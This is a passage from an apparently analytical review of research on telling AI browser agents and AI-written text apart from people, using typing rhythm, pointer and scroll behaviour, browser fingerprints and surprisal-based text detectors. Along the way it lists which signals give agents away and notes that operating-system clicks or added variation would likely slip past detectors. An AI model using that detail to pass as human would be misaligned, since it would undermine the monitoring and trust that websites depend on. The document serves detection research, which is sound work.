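*FP-Agent*, which Wang and colleagues published in May 2026, applied these measurements to AI agents. The researchers tested five commercial agents (OpenAI's Atlas Agent and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet and Meta's Manus) and two open-source ones, Browser Use and Skyvern. Each agent completed about 1,000 runs, split equally among the flight-booking, shopping and forum tasks. The 56 students, all undergraduates at one university, did each task three times on their own computers. Every visitor received a private copy of the site at a random address, so the researchers knew who had produced each event stream.

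The researchers described each session using 50 behavioural features, covering typing, scrolling and mouse use, and 418 features of the browser and computer, such as installed fonts, screen size and time zone. They trained decision-tree classifiers on 80% of the sessions, then used them to sort the remaining 20% into eight classes, one for each of the seven agents and one for humans.

The behavioural features alone gave an F1 of 0.9994, or roughly one wrong label in a test set of about 1,500 sessions. Browser features alone gave 0.82, and the two combined gave 1.0000.

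The browser features did worse mainly because three agents shared them. On a Mac, Atlas Agent, Browser Use and Claude all ran in ordinary browsers on the same test machine and looked identical. Atlas Agent ran only on Macs, so the classifier learned to label all three agents' Mac sessions as Atlas Agent. No student shared a full set of browser features with an agent, but the students had used their own computers and the agents had not. Wang and colleagues warn that such overlap could easily happen in practice.

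Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) had much more success without any behavioural data. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, they distinguished six agents from one another and from humans by combining browser features with network addresses, page-request headers and the opening message of each encrypted connection. However, all the human visits came from two Linux laptops, so the study provides little evidence about how often the method would mistake ordinary visitors for agents.

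### How the agents entered text

The agents in *FP-Agent* enter text into a page in very different ways. The table gives average times in milliseconds, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Visitor | Usual way of entering text | Release to next press | Hold time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Agent | Triggers a paste | none | none |
| Comet | Triggers a paste | none | 2.97 (1.66) |
| ChatGPT Agent | Pastes with Ctrl+V | none | 66.58 (34.46) |
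| Claude | Fills fields directly | 0.56 (0.17) | 0.94 (0.24) |
| Browser Use | Types | 5.31 (0.19) | 10.19 (0.90) |
| Skyvern | Types up to 20 characters | 9.52 (0.81) | 11.33 (0.56) |
| Manus | Types | 1.39 (0.21) | 52.92 (0.53) |
| Students | Type | 120.43 (78.74) | 97.48 (27.13) |

Comet has a hold time because on Windows it selects the whole field with Ctrl+A before pasting. The times for Claude come from the forum task, where visitors were told to type their reply and not paste it. Claude was the only agent to change its method in response, but it still left less than a millisecond between keys. Skyvern inserts most of a long text in one step and types only the last 20 characters, so a long forum reply contains very little typing to measure.

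Pasting text or filling in a field directly leaves no typing rhythm. The researchers assigned −1 to any feature they couldn't compute, so the classifier could recognise an agent by the absence of typing data. The classifier's most important behavioural feature was the presence of a paste event. Both signals would be weaker on ordinary websites, because people paste addresses and discount codes and let their browsers fill in forms. A mismatch between the reported operating system and the keyboard shortcut can be more revealing. ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac but pasted with Ctrl+V instead of the Mac shortcut, Cmd+V.

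Speed alone distinguished the agents that typed from the students. The time per character is the hold time plus the release-to-press time, and typing speeds conventionally count five characters as a word. By this measure, the students typed about 55 words per minute. Manus, the slowest of these agents, typed about 220, Skyvern about 580 and Browser Use about 770. The fastest volunteers in the study by Dhakal and colleagues reached 120 or a little more.

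Regularity mattered less to this classifier than the difference in the standard deviations might suggest. The median hold time and median inter-key time ranked third and fourth among the behavioural features, while the standard deviations ranked 29th and 31st. These low ranks don't prove regularity useless, because the spread adds little once speed has separated the groups. But the experiment can't show how well regularity would identify an agent that typed at a human pace.

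The coefficient of variation also becomes unreliable when times are this short. For key hold times, it was 0.01 for Manus and 0.28 for the students, as expected. Claude's coefficient was 0.26, almost the same as the students', although its hold times varied by only a quarter of a millisecond. At that scale, small browser delays are enough to produce a human-looking ratio.

The absolute spread is more informative here. According to Dhakal and colleagues, the largest source of timing error in their study was the USB connection, because under the USB standard a computer checks the keyboard only once every 10 milliseconds. Even if a person typed perfectly evenly, such a keyboard would add several milliseconds of irregularity. A spread of less than a millisecond therefore suggests that the keystrokes didn't come through a keyboard of that kind.

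Browser Use's typing was less consistent than its standard deviation of 0.19 milliseconds suggests. Wang and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 4.99 to 5.63 milliseconds for its average inter-key time. If all of its timings had varied by only 0.19 milliseconds, the interval from about 1,000 runs would have been more than 20 times narrower. The standard deviation probably describes variation within a run. If so, Browser Use typed very regularly in each run, but its average pace changed by several milliseconds between runs, perhaps because the agent ran on more than one operating system.

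The researchers noticed that the students often pressed a key before releasing the previous one, but none of their 50 features recorded this directly. Such a feature could be useful, since a program that finishes each keystroke before starting the next will never produce this overlap. Slow typists rarely produce it either, though, so a detector would need a fairly long text before the absence of overlap was strong evidence of a program.

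### Deletions, scrolling and the pointer

The number of deletions did not separate agents from people, even though a program doesn't hit the wrong key by accident. Delete keys made up 7% of keystrokes for Manus and 2% for Skyvern, and the students' rates were similar. Among the volunteers in the study by Dhakal and colleagues, the fastest tenth averaged close to Skyvern's rate, and the slowest tenth averaged above Manus's.

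The deletions had different causes. Manus pressed delete before it started to type, apparently to clear the field. Skyvern typed an entry, deleted all of it and typed another that meant much the same thing, possibly because its language model had produced several versions and the agent was trying them in turn. People usually delete a few characters in the middle of a text because they hit the wrong key or thought of a better word. A simple count of deletions doesn't capture these differences. A detector that recorded where each deletion fell and what the visitor typed next could probably distinguish the three patterns, although Wang and colleagues didn't test one.

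Counts of other events had a similar weakness. Browser Use clears each field before typing, so in the flight-booking task the page recorded about twice as many form-field changes as it did for other agents. This helped distinguish Browser Use from other agents, but not from people, because the number of changes a person makes depends mostly on the form.

The students scrolled smoothly, while the agents scrolled in jumps. Skyvern and Manus mostly jumped straight to the element they needed, Atlas Agent, Claude, Comet and ChatGPT Agent moved down the page in separate bursts, and Browser Use did both. Wang and colleagues think the direct jumps come from agents that read the page's code and the bursts from agents that look at screenshots. The students generally scrolled for longer than the agents, but ChatGPT Agent scrolled for longer and further than the students.

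Pointer movement gave a cleaner separation. For every agent, the page recorded a single movement event at the target, followed immediately by a click, whereas the students moved the pointer continuously between clicks. The range of curvature in the pointer's path was the second most important behavioural feature, just ahead of the median hold time. The score of 0.9994 therefore covers typing, scrolling and pointer movement together, and the researchers didn't report one for typing alone.

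### The comparison with Cloudflare

Wang and colleagues also compared their classifier, FP-Agent, with the free bot controls of Cloudflare, a company that protects a large share of the world's websites. They switched on two controls meant for AI bots and had each agent repeat the tasks. Cloudflare stopped only Manus, while FP-Agent recognised all seven agents. Manus is in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it because it identifies itself. Cloudflare also blocked some requests from servers belonging to Anthropic, Perplexity and OpenAI, but Claude, Comet and ChatGPT Agent still finished their tasks.

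The comparison favours FP-Agent because its classifier had trained on hundreds of runs by each of these agents on the same site, while Cloudflare's controls have to work on millions of different sites and mostly target crawlers, programs that collect pages in bulk. Still, the result shows that a website using the free controls shouldn't expect them to stop agents that don't identify themselves. Fayolle and colleagues found much the same in early 2026, when five of their six agents got past Cloudflare's free blocking tools with default settings, as did cURL, a simple download program that identifies itself. The researchers concluded from their logs that the blocking applies only to traffic from known data centres, and theirs came from a university.

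### How far the typing results carry

Students are a narrow sample, but this probably matters little for typing speed, because older or less practised people tend to type more slowly, which puts them even further from the agents. The people most at risk of being mistaken for agents are those who don't type every character themselves, such as users of dictation software, password managers or programs that expand abbreviations. Their text can appear all at once, as Claude's does.

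The small number of human sessions is a more serious limit. Only about 109 of the 546 were in the test set. Even if a detector makes no mistakes on 109 sessions, its real false alarm rate could be almost 3%, which would be far too high for a busy shop. The sessions also came from just 56 students, each of whom contributed several. If some of a student's sessions were in the training data and others in the test data, the classifier had already seen how that student typed, which made the test easier than classifying a stranger.

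When the researchers trained the behavioural classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, F1 fell to 0.80 for the forum, 0.74 for shopping and 0.63 for flight booking. Adding browser features kept it between 0.93 and 0.97. These scores cover all eight classes, so a drop may mean that the classifier confused one agent with another more often than it mistook agents for people. Even so, a website couldn't expect the same accuracy from a classifier trained on someone else's forms.

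The behavioural classifier's score took about three minutes to level off, by which time most agents had finished their task. With browser features added, it levelled off after about one minute.

The classifier had been trained on all seven agents in the test and had to label each session as human or as one of those agents. The results therefore don't show whether it would label a new agent as human or as one of the seven. Many new agents would probably be detectable because they type faster than any person can, but an agent that pastes its text might have little in its typing record to distinguish it from a person who does the same.

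The harness sets the typing times, so replacing the language model would leave the fixed delays of Skyvern and Browser Use unchanged. The model can influence whether an agent types at all, though, as Claude's response to the forum instructions suggests. Choudhary and colleagues also traced their agents' signature to browser automation, but their study can't confirm the typing results because none of its human sessions included typing.

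A detector that relies on 5-millisecond gaps would also need new recordings as soon as a software update changed that delay, and updates can come quickly. Wang and colleagues tested version 0.9.2 of Browser Use, while Fayolle and colleagues used versions 0.11.5 to 0.11.9 in January and February 2026. All the agents in *FP-Agent* also ran with default settings, and none tried to type like a person.

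## Pointer movement, clicks and scrolling

An agent that pastes its text leaves no typing rhythm, but it usually still has to click. When a person clicks with a mouse, the page can record the pointer's path to the click, because browsers report the pointer's position many times a second while it moves. The page can also measure how long the click lasted from the timestamps of the button's press and release.

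### How a hand moves a pointer

People rarely move a pointer in a straight line. They often overshoot the target and come back, and even a resting hand shifts the pointer slightly. One measure of straightness is the distance between the start and end of a movement divided by the length of the path. A perfectly straight movement gives 1, and a 625-pixel path that ends 500 pixels from its start gives 0.8. Choudhary and colleagues reported an average of 0.55 for people solving CAPTCHAs, so the path was nearly twice as long as it had to be. They also computed the entropy of the pointer's direction, using 20 bins of 18 degrees each. The human average was 2.8 bits, out of a possible 4.32.

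Movement time follows a pattern too. Fitts's law, which the psychologist Paul Fitts published in 1954, relates the time T that people need to reach a target to its distance D and its width W:

T = a + b log₂(2D/W)

The logarithm is the index of difficulty, in bits, and researchers estimate the constants a and b separately for each pointing device. For a mouse, *Evaluation of the Leap Motion Controller as a New Contact-Free Pointing Device* found a to be about 259 milliseconds and b about 102 milliseconds per bit. If a button is 40 pixels wide and its centre is 320 pixels away, 2D/W is 640/40 = 16. The base-2 logarithm of 16 is 4, so with the constants rounded to 260 and 100, the predicted time is 260 + 4 × 100 = 660 milliseconds. Halving the distance or doubling the button's width reduces the difficulty to 3 bits and the predicted time to 560 milliseconds.

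These figures are approximate, because the constants also depend on which version of the index researchers use. A common alternative, log₂(D/W + 1), gives 3.2 bits for the same button. *Controlling a Mouse Pointer with a Single-Channel EEG Sensor* notes that this version avoids the negative values that the original gives for large, close targets.

The law makes sense if an aimed movement is a series of corrections. *Intermittent Active Inference* describes a model by Crossman and Goodeve in which people approach a target in short submovements that all take the same time and have the same relative error. Suppose each submovement takes 200 milliseconds and covers three quarters of the remaining distance. If the pointer starts 320 pixels from the centre of a 40-pixel button, the first submovement brings it to 80 pixels from the centre and the second to 20, which is the button's edge. Together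 they take 400 milliseconds, the same as the 4 × 100 in the example. From 1,280 pixels away, the pointer would need three submovements, so quadrupling the distance adds only 200 milliseconds. In general, if each submovement leaves a fraction p of the remaining distance, the pointer reaches the target's edge after n submovements, where pⁿD = W/2 and therefore n = log₂(2D/W) / log₂(1/p).

People need corrections because their muscles are imprecise, especially at speed. According to *Reinforcement learning control of a biomechanical model of the upper extremity*, most explanations of Fitts's law attribute it to this imprecision. In *The type 1 submovement conundrum*, people reached for a target with a finger, and in the most common type of correction, the finger stopped or turned back. But the researchers had picked the target that people overshot most, so these corrections are probably less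 common elsewhere.

People's clicks vary in where they land and how long they last. According to *Utility of Crowdsourced User Experiments for Measuring the Central Tendency*, researchers usually assume that people's clicks scatter across a target in a bell curve that widens with the target. Choudhary and colleagues give 110 milliseconds as the average length of a person's click, with a standard deviation of 30 milliseconds.

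People move the pointer less regularly in ordinary browsing than in these experiments. Fitts's law describes people under time pressure, as *On the Measurement of Movement Difficulty in the Standard Approach* points out, whereas someone reading a web page may stop halfway to a button to finish a sentence. One slow movement therefore means little, but over many clicks people should still tend to take longer to reach targets that are small or far away.

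### How agents point, click and scroll

Many agents, including the seven that Wang and colleagues tested, move the pointer straight to each target in a single jump, leaving no path. The pointer reaches a tiny link across the screen as quickly as a large button nearby, so Fitts's law doesn't apply.

By default, Playwright clicks the exact centre of an element, so repeated clicks on the same button land on the same point. An agent that chooses coordinates from a screenshot can click away from the centre, and click positions seem to differ between models. In *Known By Their Actions*, the spread of click positions was one of the measurements that helped the classifier recognise models after random delays had disturbed their timing.

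When someone turns a mouse wheel or slides two fingers on a trackpad, the browser reports a wheel event and then a scroll event as the page moves. None of the 1,025 agent sessions in Choudhary and colleagues' study contained a wheel event, and when the agent did scroll, it scrolled at very regular intervals. But people can also scroll without triggering a wheel event, by dragging the scroll bar or pressing the space bar. The human sessions contained no scrolling, so the study can't show how much more regular the agent's scrolling was than a person's.

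Straight pointer paths are becoming a less reliable sign of a bot. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) advises researchers to log pointer speed, pauses and hovering, since most basic bots move in unnaturally precise straight lines, but warns that newer models already add slight variations.

### Humans, bots and agents

In a July 2026 study, Choudhary and colleagues first asked whether a detector trained only on humans and bots would recognise an AI agent. Their human data came from a public collection of more than 14,000 sessions in which people solved CAPTCHAs with a mouse. For the agent data, Claude did ten tasks through Playwright, including filling in a form, logging in, reading Wikipedia and dragging an object across a page.

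The researchers simulated the bots by drawing 5,000 sets of measurements from bell curves, without running any bot software. About a third represented bots that produce no pointer, scroll or keyboard events, another third simple scripts, and the rest bots that try to look human. The average click lasted 50 milliseconds for the simple scripts and 85 for the human-like bots.

The researchers trained four detectors on data from humans and bots only, then tested them on the agent sessions. A simple neural network labelled 39.1% of these sessions as human. SAINT, a transformer designed for tables of data, labelled 34.5% as human, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, labelled 30.0% as human. XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors, labelled every session as a bot.

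Choudhary and colleagues conclude that the gap is structural, because a detector with two labels can't represent three kinds of visitor. XGBoost counts against this, since it used the same two labels and missed nothing. The researchers also acknowledge that a two-label detector would catch agents if it were trained on agents labeled as bots. The gap more likely arose because the detectors weren't trained on any agents. The neural network and SAINT also weren't very confident about the agents, giving them a 63% probability of being bots on average.

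The 39.1% and 34.5% figures probably depend on the simulation, although the researchers describe them as independent of it. The simulated bots helped determine each detector's boundary between bot and human, so different bots could have produced a larger or smaller gap. The experiment shows that a detector trained without agents can miss many of them, but not how many a commercial detector would miss.

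Adding "agent" as a third label solved the problem. The researchers trained three kinds of model ten times each, on 1,025 sessions per class with different random splits, and all 30 runs had a perfect F1 for agents. The few errors were between humans and simulated bots. Each test set contained only about 154 agent sessions, so a perfect result is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 2.4%. The paper also reports 22,990 predictions without a miss, but that figure counts each agent session ten times.

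### The search through 9,401 feature sets

Collecting and maintaining many measurements takes a lot of resources, so the researchers looked for the smallest set that would still work. They had 17 numerical measurements of behaviour and trained a detector on each of the 9,401 possible combinations of one to five measurements. A combination passed if its detector caught every agent, including those that tried to imitate people.

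| Measurements in the set | Sets tested | Sets that caught every agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 1 |
| 2 | 136 | 4 |
| 3 | 680 | 51 |
| 4 | 2,380 | 309 |
| 5 | 6,188 | 1,168 |

The straightness of the pointer's path was the only single measurement that counted as successful, and only because it labelled every session "agent". The best pair of measurements was the pointer event rate (movement events per second) and the share of clicks that followed a sudden jump of the pointer, with a precision of 0.994 for agents.

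This second measurement counted only jumps of more than 100 pixels in under 50 milliseconds, just before a click. It was zero for every agent session and averaged about 0.05 for people. A person can produce such a jump by flicking the mouse, but an agent that generates one movement event every few seconds can't, because its events are too far apart in time. A detector that treated these jumps as a sign of automation would therefore flag people and miss agents.

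The researchers also started with all 17 measurements and repeatedly removed the one whose loss did the least harm. The first eight removals raised the average F1 across humans, bots and agents from 0.987 to 0.996, because the detector had been fitting noise. After fifteen removals, only the pointer event rate and the standard deviation of click length remained. With these two measurements, the detector caught every agent and labelled no human or bot an agent, but it was worse at telling humans from bots, which lowered the average F1 to 0.904. With the event rate alone, it caught only 70% of the unmodified agents.

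The four measurements meant to capture the model's thinking were among the first ten removed. They were the variance of the gaps between actions, the share of gaps longer than a second, the share shorter than a second, and the time before the first action. Removing them did not reduce detections, so the researchers concluded that the signal came from the automation software.

The removals alone don't prove this. Many measurements in the study carry the same information, so the detector could have lost almost any one of them, including the share of clicks after a jump, without becoming less accurate. A model's thinking might still leave a usable trace that this detector didn't rely on. Better evidence comes from a test in which the agent's actions were planned in advance and carried out with replayed human movements. No model was thinking between those actions, yet the detector still caught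 every session.

Other features may also have contributed to the pair's result. According to the paper, every feature set included seven yes-or-no features, such as whether the page had recorded any keystrokes. No human session contained typing, so that feature alone would separate many agents from people. The paper isn't entirely clear on this point, though, because the detector based on straightness labelled every session "agent", and it should have done better if it had access to such features.

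### Did the tasks give the agents away?

The human sessions involved only a mouse, while the agent typed, scrolled and moved between pages, so a detector could have learned to recognise CAPTCHA-solving rather than people. Choudhary and colleagues tested this by removing every feature that depended directly on typing, scrolling or the gaps between actions. Nine numerical measurements remained, covering the pointer's path and event rate, the length of clicks and the entropy of the intervals between events. Agent F1 stayed at 1.000, even without the yes-or-no features. The average F1 across all three classes fell by about 0.01 because humans and bots became slightly harder to tell apart.

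This is good evidence that the result didn't depend entirely on typing and scrolling. But a measurement can be available in both sets of data and still depend on the task. Solving a CAPTCHA involves a lot of pointer movement, while someone reading an article may not touch the mouse for a minute. A low pointer event rate could therefore reflect reading rather than automation. The test also used all nine measurements together, so it doesn't show that the successful pair would work without the yes-or-no features.

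The recording methods also differed. For the human data, the pointer's position was recorded at fixed intervals, typically 240 times a second, and the researchers converted these positions into events. The agent's events came directly from the browser. This may explain some of the difference in event rates, and removing task-related measurements can't correct for it. The difference in click length is more convincing, because recording about every 4 milliseconds can blur a measurement slightly but can't turn a 2-millisecond click into a 110-millisecond one.

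Touchscreens pose another problem because they have no pointer to move. To support older websites, browsers usually follow a tap with a simulated mouse movement, press and release almost at once, which closely resembles an agent's click. A website can look for the touch events that come before the simulated ones, but a detector trained only on mouse users might flag people on phones. The fairest test would have people and agents do the same tasks on the same site, with the same recording script and a variety of devices.

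### Agents that read screenshots and agents that read code

Kang and colleagues came closer to this in a June 2026 study of how to tell which agent was at work. They had six agents and 30 people visit the same seven pages, each with a small task. One page had an email form, and another had a button that appeared only when the pointer was over a panel.

How an agent read the page affected how it acted. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT worked from screenshots alone. On the email form they moved the pointer more than 150 pixels, and they pressed about 40 to 70 keys in a session. Skyvern and AutoGen combined screenshots with a list of the page's buttons, fields and links. They generally moved the pointer much less and pressed almost no keys, even though they submitted text. An agent with only a screenshot must point to a place and type there, whereas one with a list of elements can tell the software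 to fill in a particular field.

The longer pointer movements don't necessarily mean that the screenshot agents moved the pointer like people. Kang and colleagues measured the total distance between recorded positions, and two isolated events 150 pixels apart give the same total as a smooth curve of that length, so their result is compatible with the jumps that Wang and colleagues saw.

Browser Use, which mainly reads the page's code, varied most from one session to the next. Kang and colleagues suggest that it sometimes had to fill in a field again because its numbering of the page's elements was out of date. Only Browser Use and AutoGen clicked the hidden button. Both work from descriptions of the page that can include things a screenshot doesn't show. Skyvern didn't click the button, even though it also had a list of elements.

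Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the last page in all 30 of their runs, which was the most consistent behaviour and did not involve the pointer. The researchers attribute this to the agents planning the whole list of pages before they start and then dropping the final item.

Kang and colleagues' classifier used only behaviour and identified all six agents and the humans without a mistake. Its inputs included which pages a visitor had opened, so the skipped page probably made the task easier. With only 30 human sessions, the false alarm rate could still be about 10% despite the perfect score.

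### Traces of the harness and traces of the model

Three of Kang and colleagues' agents, AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern, all ran on GPT-5.4-mini. The classifier still told them apart perfectly, so their differences must come mainly from their harnesses. Some traces of the software, such as the browser and network details that Fayolle and colleagues used, appear before a visitor does anything on the page.

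The model also affects behavior, mostly through the actions the agent chooses. *Known By Their Actions* ran three models in the same harness and used a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier had no timing data, only the types of action, click positions, key use, scrolling and movement between pages. Its F1 was between 0.70 and 0.73, compared with about 0.33 for guessing, even when the training and test sessions came from different inference engines.

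These choices also depend on the task and the instructions. A classifier trained on one of two sets of Wikipedia questions reached an F1 of 0.75 to 0.79 on that set but only 0.41 to 0.50 on the other. In a separate test with four models, giving every agent the same browsing procedure cut F1 from 0.92 to 0.44. Retraining on sessions that followed the procedure raised it to 0.96, so the models still differed, but in other ways.

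A trace of the harness shows that a visitor is automated, but not whether a language model is controlling it. Companies routinely test their own websites with ordinary Playwright scripts that use no AI. Those scripts should produce the same very short clicks as Claude did in Choudhary and colleagues' study. The study's simulated bots had longer clicks because the researchers had set an average of 50 milliseconds even for the simple scripts. The perfect F1 for agents therefore doesn't show that the detector could tell an AI agent from an ordinary Playwright script.

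Choudhary and colleagues expect their results to apply to other tools that control Chrome through the same channel as Playwright, but they haven't tested this. They expect their detector to miss agents that send clicks through the operating system, because the browser handles those clicks much as it handles clicks from a real mouse.

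## Uniform phrasing

A forum that stores only finished posts has their text to examine, but no keystrokes or pointer paths. AI agents can write about anything, so most text detectors analyze form rather than subject matter. They measure how predictable the words are, how much that predictability varies, how long the sentences are, and which words recur.

### Surprisal

A language model estimates how likely each possible next word is, given the words before it. (Strictly, models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The surprisal of a word is

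S = −log₂ P

where P is the probability that the model gave to that word. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with a probability of 1/16 has 4 bits, and one with a probability of 1/512 has 9. A detector usually can't know which model wrote a text, so it computes surprisal with a model of its own, often GPT-2, a small one from 2019.

In one invented four-word passage, the words have surprisals of 4, 4, 5 and 3 bits. In another, they have surprisals of 1, 9, 2 and 4 bits. Both passages average 4 bits, so a detector that uses only the average can't distinguish them. But the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.5 in the first passage and 9.5 in the second. The second is closer to how people are thought to write, with mostly expected words and an occasional very unexpected one.

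Many papers report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal. Both passages have a perplexity of 16, as if the model had been choosing among 16 equally likely words each time, so perplexity doesn't show the difference either.

### Early detectors

The first detectors relied on averages. A model writes by picking likely words, so a text with low average surprisal was more likely to come from a machine. Some detectors averaged each word's rank in the model's list of likely next words instead of using its probability.

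Average token likelihood is a weak signal on its own. *Token-Level Likelihood-Array Regression for Membership Inference and AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) paired 600 human passages with machine-written counterparts. On text from Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash, average likelihood gave an AUC between 0.54 and 0.73, depending on which model computed it. A classifier trained on the likelihoods of individual tokens scored at least 0.98. Most of the information was therefore in the pattern across tokens, which averaging discards, although the classifier was trained and tested on the same four kinds of text.

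DetectGPT, from 2023, made slightly altered copies of a passage and checked how much less probable they were than the original. Changing a few words tends to make machine text less probable, because the model had already picked high-probability wording, while changes to human text can raise or lower its probability. Fast-DetectGPT replaced the altered copies with a calculation that needs less computing. Binoculars compares a text's perplexity across two related models, which helps to correct for subjects that make any text hard to predict. All three reduce a text to one score, and researchers now use them mainly as baselines for newer methods.

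### A detector built on variation

Basani and Chen (2025), in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*, built a detector called DivEye on the idea that surprisal varies more in human writing than in AI writing. They first used GPT-2 to measure surprisal in 200 human essays and 200 GPT-4 Turbo essays on similar topics. The variance was clearly lower in the GPT-4 Turbo essays.

DivEye reduces each text to nine numbers. Four are the mean, variance, skewness (whether a few very surprising words stretch the distribution to one side) and kurtosis (how common extreme values are) of the surprisals. Two more are the mean and variance of the changes in surprisal from one token to the next. In the invented passages, these changes are 0, 1 and −2 in the first and 8, −7 and 2 in the second. The last three numbers describe the differences between successive changes, which are 1 and −3 in the first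 passage and −15 and 9 in the second. They are the variance, entropy and autocorrelation (whether neighbouring values are related) of these differences. A classifier made of decision trees then learns from labelled texts how to combine all nine numbers.

The mean change in surprisal, one of the nine features, can hardly matter. The changes in a passage always add up to the last surprisal minus the first, so in a long text their mean is close to zero whoever wrote it. The three features that measure how the changes themselves change mattered most, with 39.4% of the classifier's total feature importance.

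Basani and Chen tested DivEye on two large public collections of human and machine text, MAGE and RAID. The table gives the AUC for DivEye and two older methods.

| Test | DivEye | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE, many subjects, one model (GPT-J) | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| MAGE, stories only, many models | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| MAGE, many subjects and models | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
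| MAGE, model absent from training (BLOOM-7B) | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| MAGE, subject absent from training | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| MAGE, subjects and models absent from training | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| RAID, 8 subjects and 12 models | 0.98 | 0.84 | not given |

DivEye detected 93.6% of machine texts on RAID, with a false alarm rate of 5%. It wrongly flagged about 26% of human texts on the MAGE test that covers many subjects and models.

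The comparison favours DivEye, because its classifier trained on labelled examples from each collection, while the older methods only need a cut-off. Most of the machine texts also came from models that are several years old. The paper reports an AUC of 0.87 for text paraphrased by GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it gives the same accuracy figures, to two decimal places, as it does for subjects and models absent from training. One of the results may be a copying error.

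### Sentence length and word habits

Detectors also measure "burstiness", but the term has several meanings. For posting times, it compares the spread of the intervals between posts with their mean. In *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025), it is the variance of perplexity from one sentence to the next. In *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026), it is how much a poem's lines vary in length. The models' poems varied less in line length than the human poems and reused a smaller set of line endings.

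An agent's posts also vary less in length than a person's. In *Social Simulacra in the Wild*, Goyal, Pal and colleagues (2026) compared Moltbook with Reddit communities on the same topics. They computed the coefficient of variation of several writing habits for each author with at least five posts or comments. The average for word count was 0.52 on Moltbook and 0.82 on Reddit, and the average for sentence length was 0.33 on Moltbook and 0.47 on Reddit. But agents varied slightly more than people in how often they used exclamation marks or words expressing certainty, so they were mostly more consistent in length.

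Individual agents were also easy to recognise. Given a text by one of 50 authors, a classifier picked the right author 89.6% of the time on Moltbook and 45.8% on Reddit. Some of that accuracy came from each author's favourite topics. When the classifier used only eight measures of style, its accuracy was 48.6% on Moltbook and 14.7% on Reddit.

AI models can use a more varied vocabulary than people do, which is an exception to the simple rule that machines vary less. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) measured 14 features of style in about 45,000 texts by people and eight open models. The most consistent signs of AI writing were a more varied vocabulary and a higher entropy of word frequencies, meaning that the texts spread their word use more evenly. On average, the models' vocabulary was two standard deviations more varied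 than people's.

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found the opposite in reviews of scientific papers. The number of different words divided by the total number of words was 0.73 for people and between 0.57 and 0.70 for 12 models. Length could explain much of this gap, because common words repeat and the ratio falls as a text gets longer. The models' reviews averaged 194 to 516 words, compared with 155 for the human reviews.

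A text can also use many different words and still combine them in familiar ways. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that people followed the same three words with a wider range of fourth words than models did. Some combinations become catchphrases, such as "my human", which Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, found in 9.4% of messages from Moltbook's first days. Such phrases are easy to search for, but they identify agents from a particular place and time rather than machines in general.

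### Many answers, one idea

Sameness is easier to see when many texts answer the same request. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended questions that people had asked a chatbot. They selected 100 and ran each one 50 times on each of more than 70 models, at settings that allow a lot of randomness.

The answers were compared using embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two texts is close to 1 when their lists point in nearly the same direction. For 79% of the combinations of model and question, the 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82.

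Different models sometimes used exactly the same words. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two versions of Qwen produced the same nine-word motto for a page about success and wealth. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, Jiang and colleagues found two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

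Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed part of these data and questioned the original study's baseline, which was the similarity between answers to different questions (about 0.11). Any two sensible answers to the same question will be more similar than that. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61.2% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The convergence is therefore smaller than it first appeared, but two to three times as many pairs exceed 0.8 as would be expected if the answers expressed different ideas.

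The time metaphors didn't form two clusters either. Of the original answers that Schaeffer and colleagues obtained, 90.2% used the river, only 3.3% used weaving, and the rest used many rarer images. Of the answers they collected from 15 newer models, 80.5% used the river.

Neither study compares the models' answers with people's. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and people might choose it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers through crowdsourcing, but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them. A moderator can therefore infer little from a high similarity score until someone has measured how similar people's answers to the same question are.

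### Why training on human ratings may narrow output

Developers usually train a chatbot on human ratings. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty limits how far it drifts from the original model.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows how training on ratings can turn a slight preference into a near-certainty. Suppose a model is equally likely to use either of two synonyms before this training, and 60% of raters prefer the first. The reward model learns odds of 1.5 to 1. If β is the weight of the penalty for departing from the original model, the best strategy is to choose the first word with odds of 1.5 to the power of 1/β. With β = 1, the odds stay at 1.5 to 1 and the model uses the first word 60% of the time, matching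 the raters' preference. With β = 0.1, the odds rise to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the model uses it 98% of the time.

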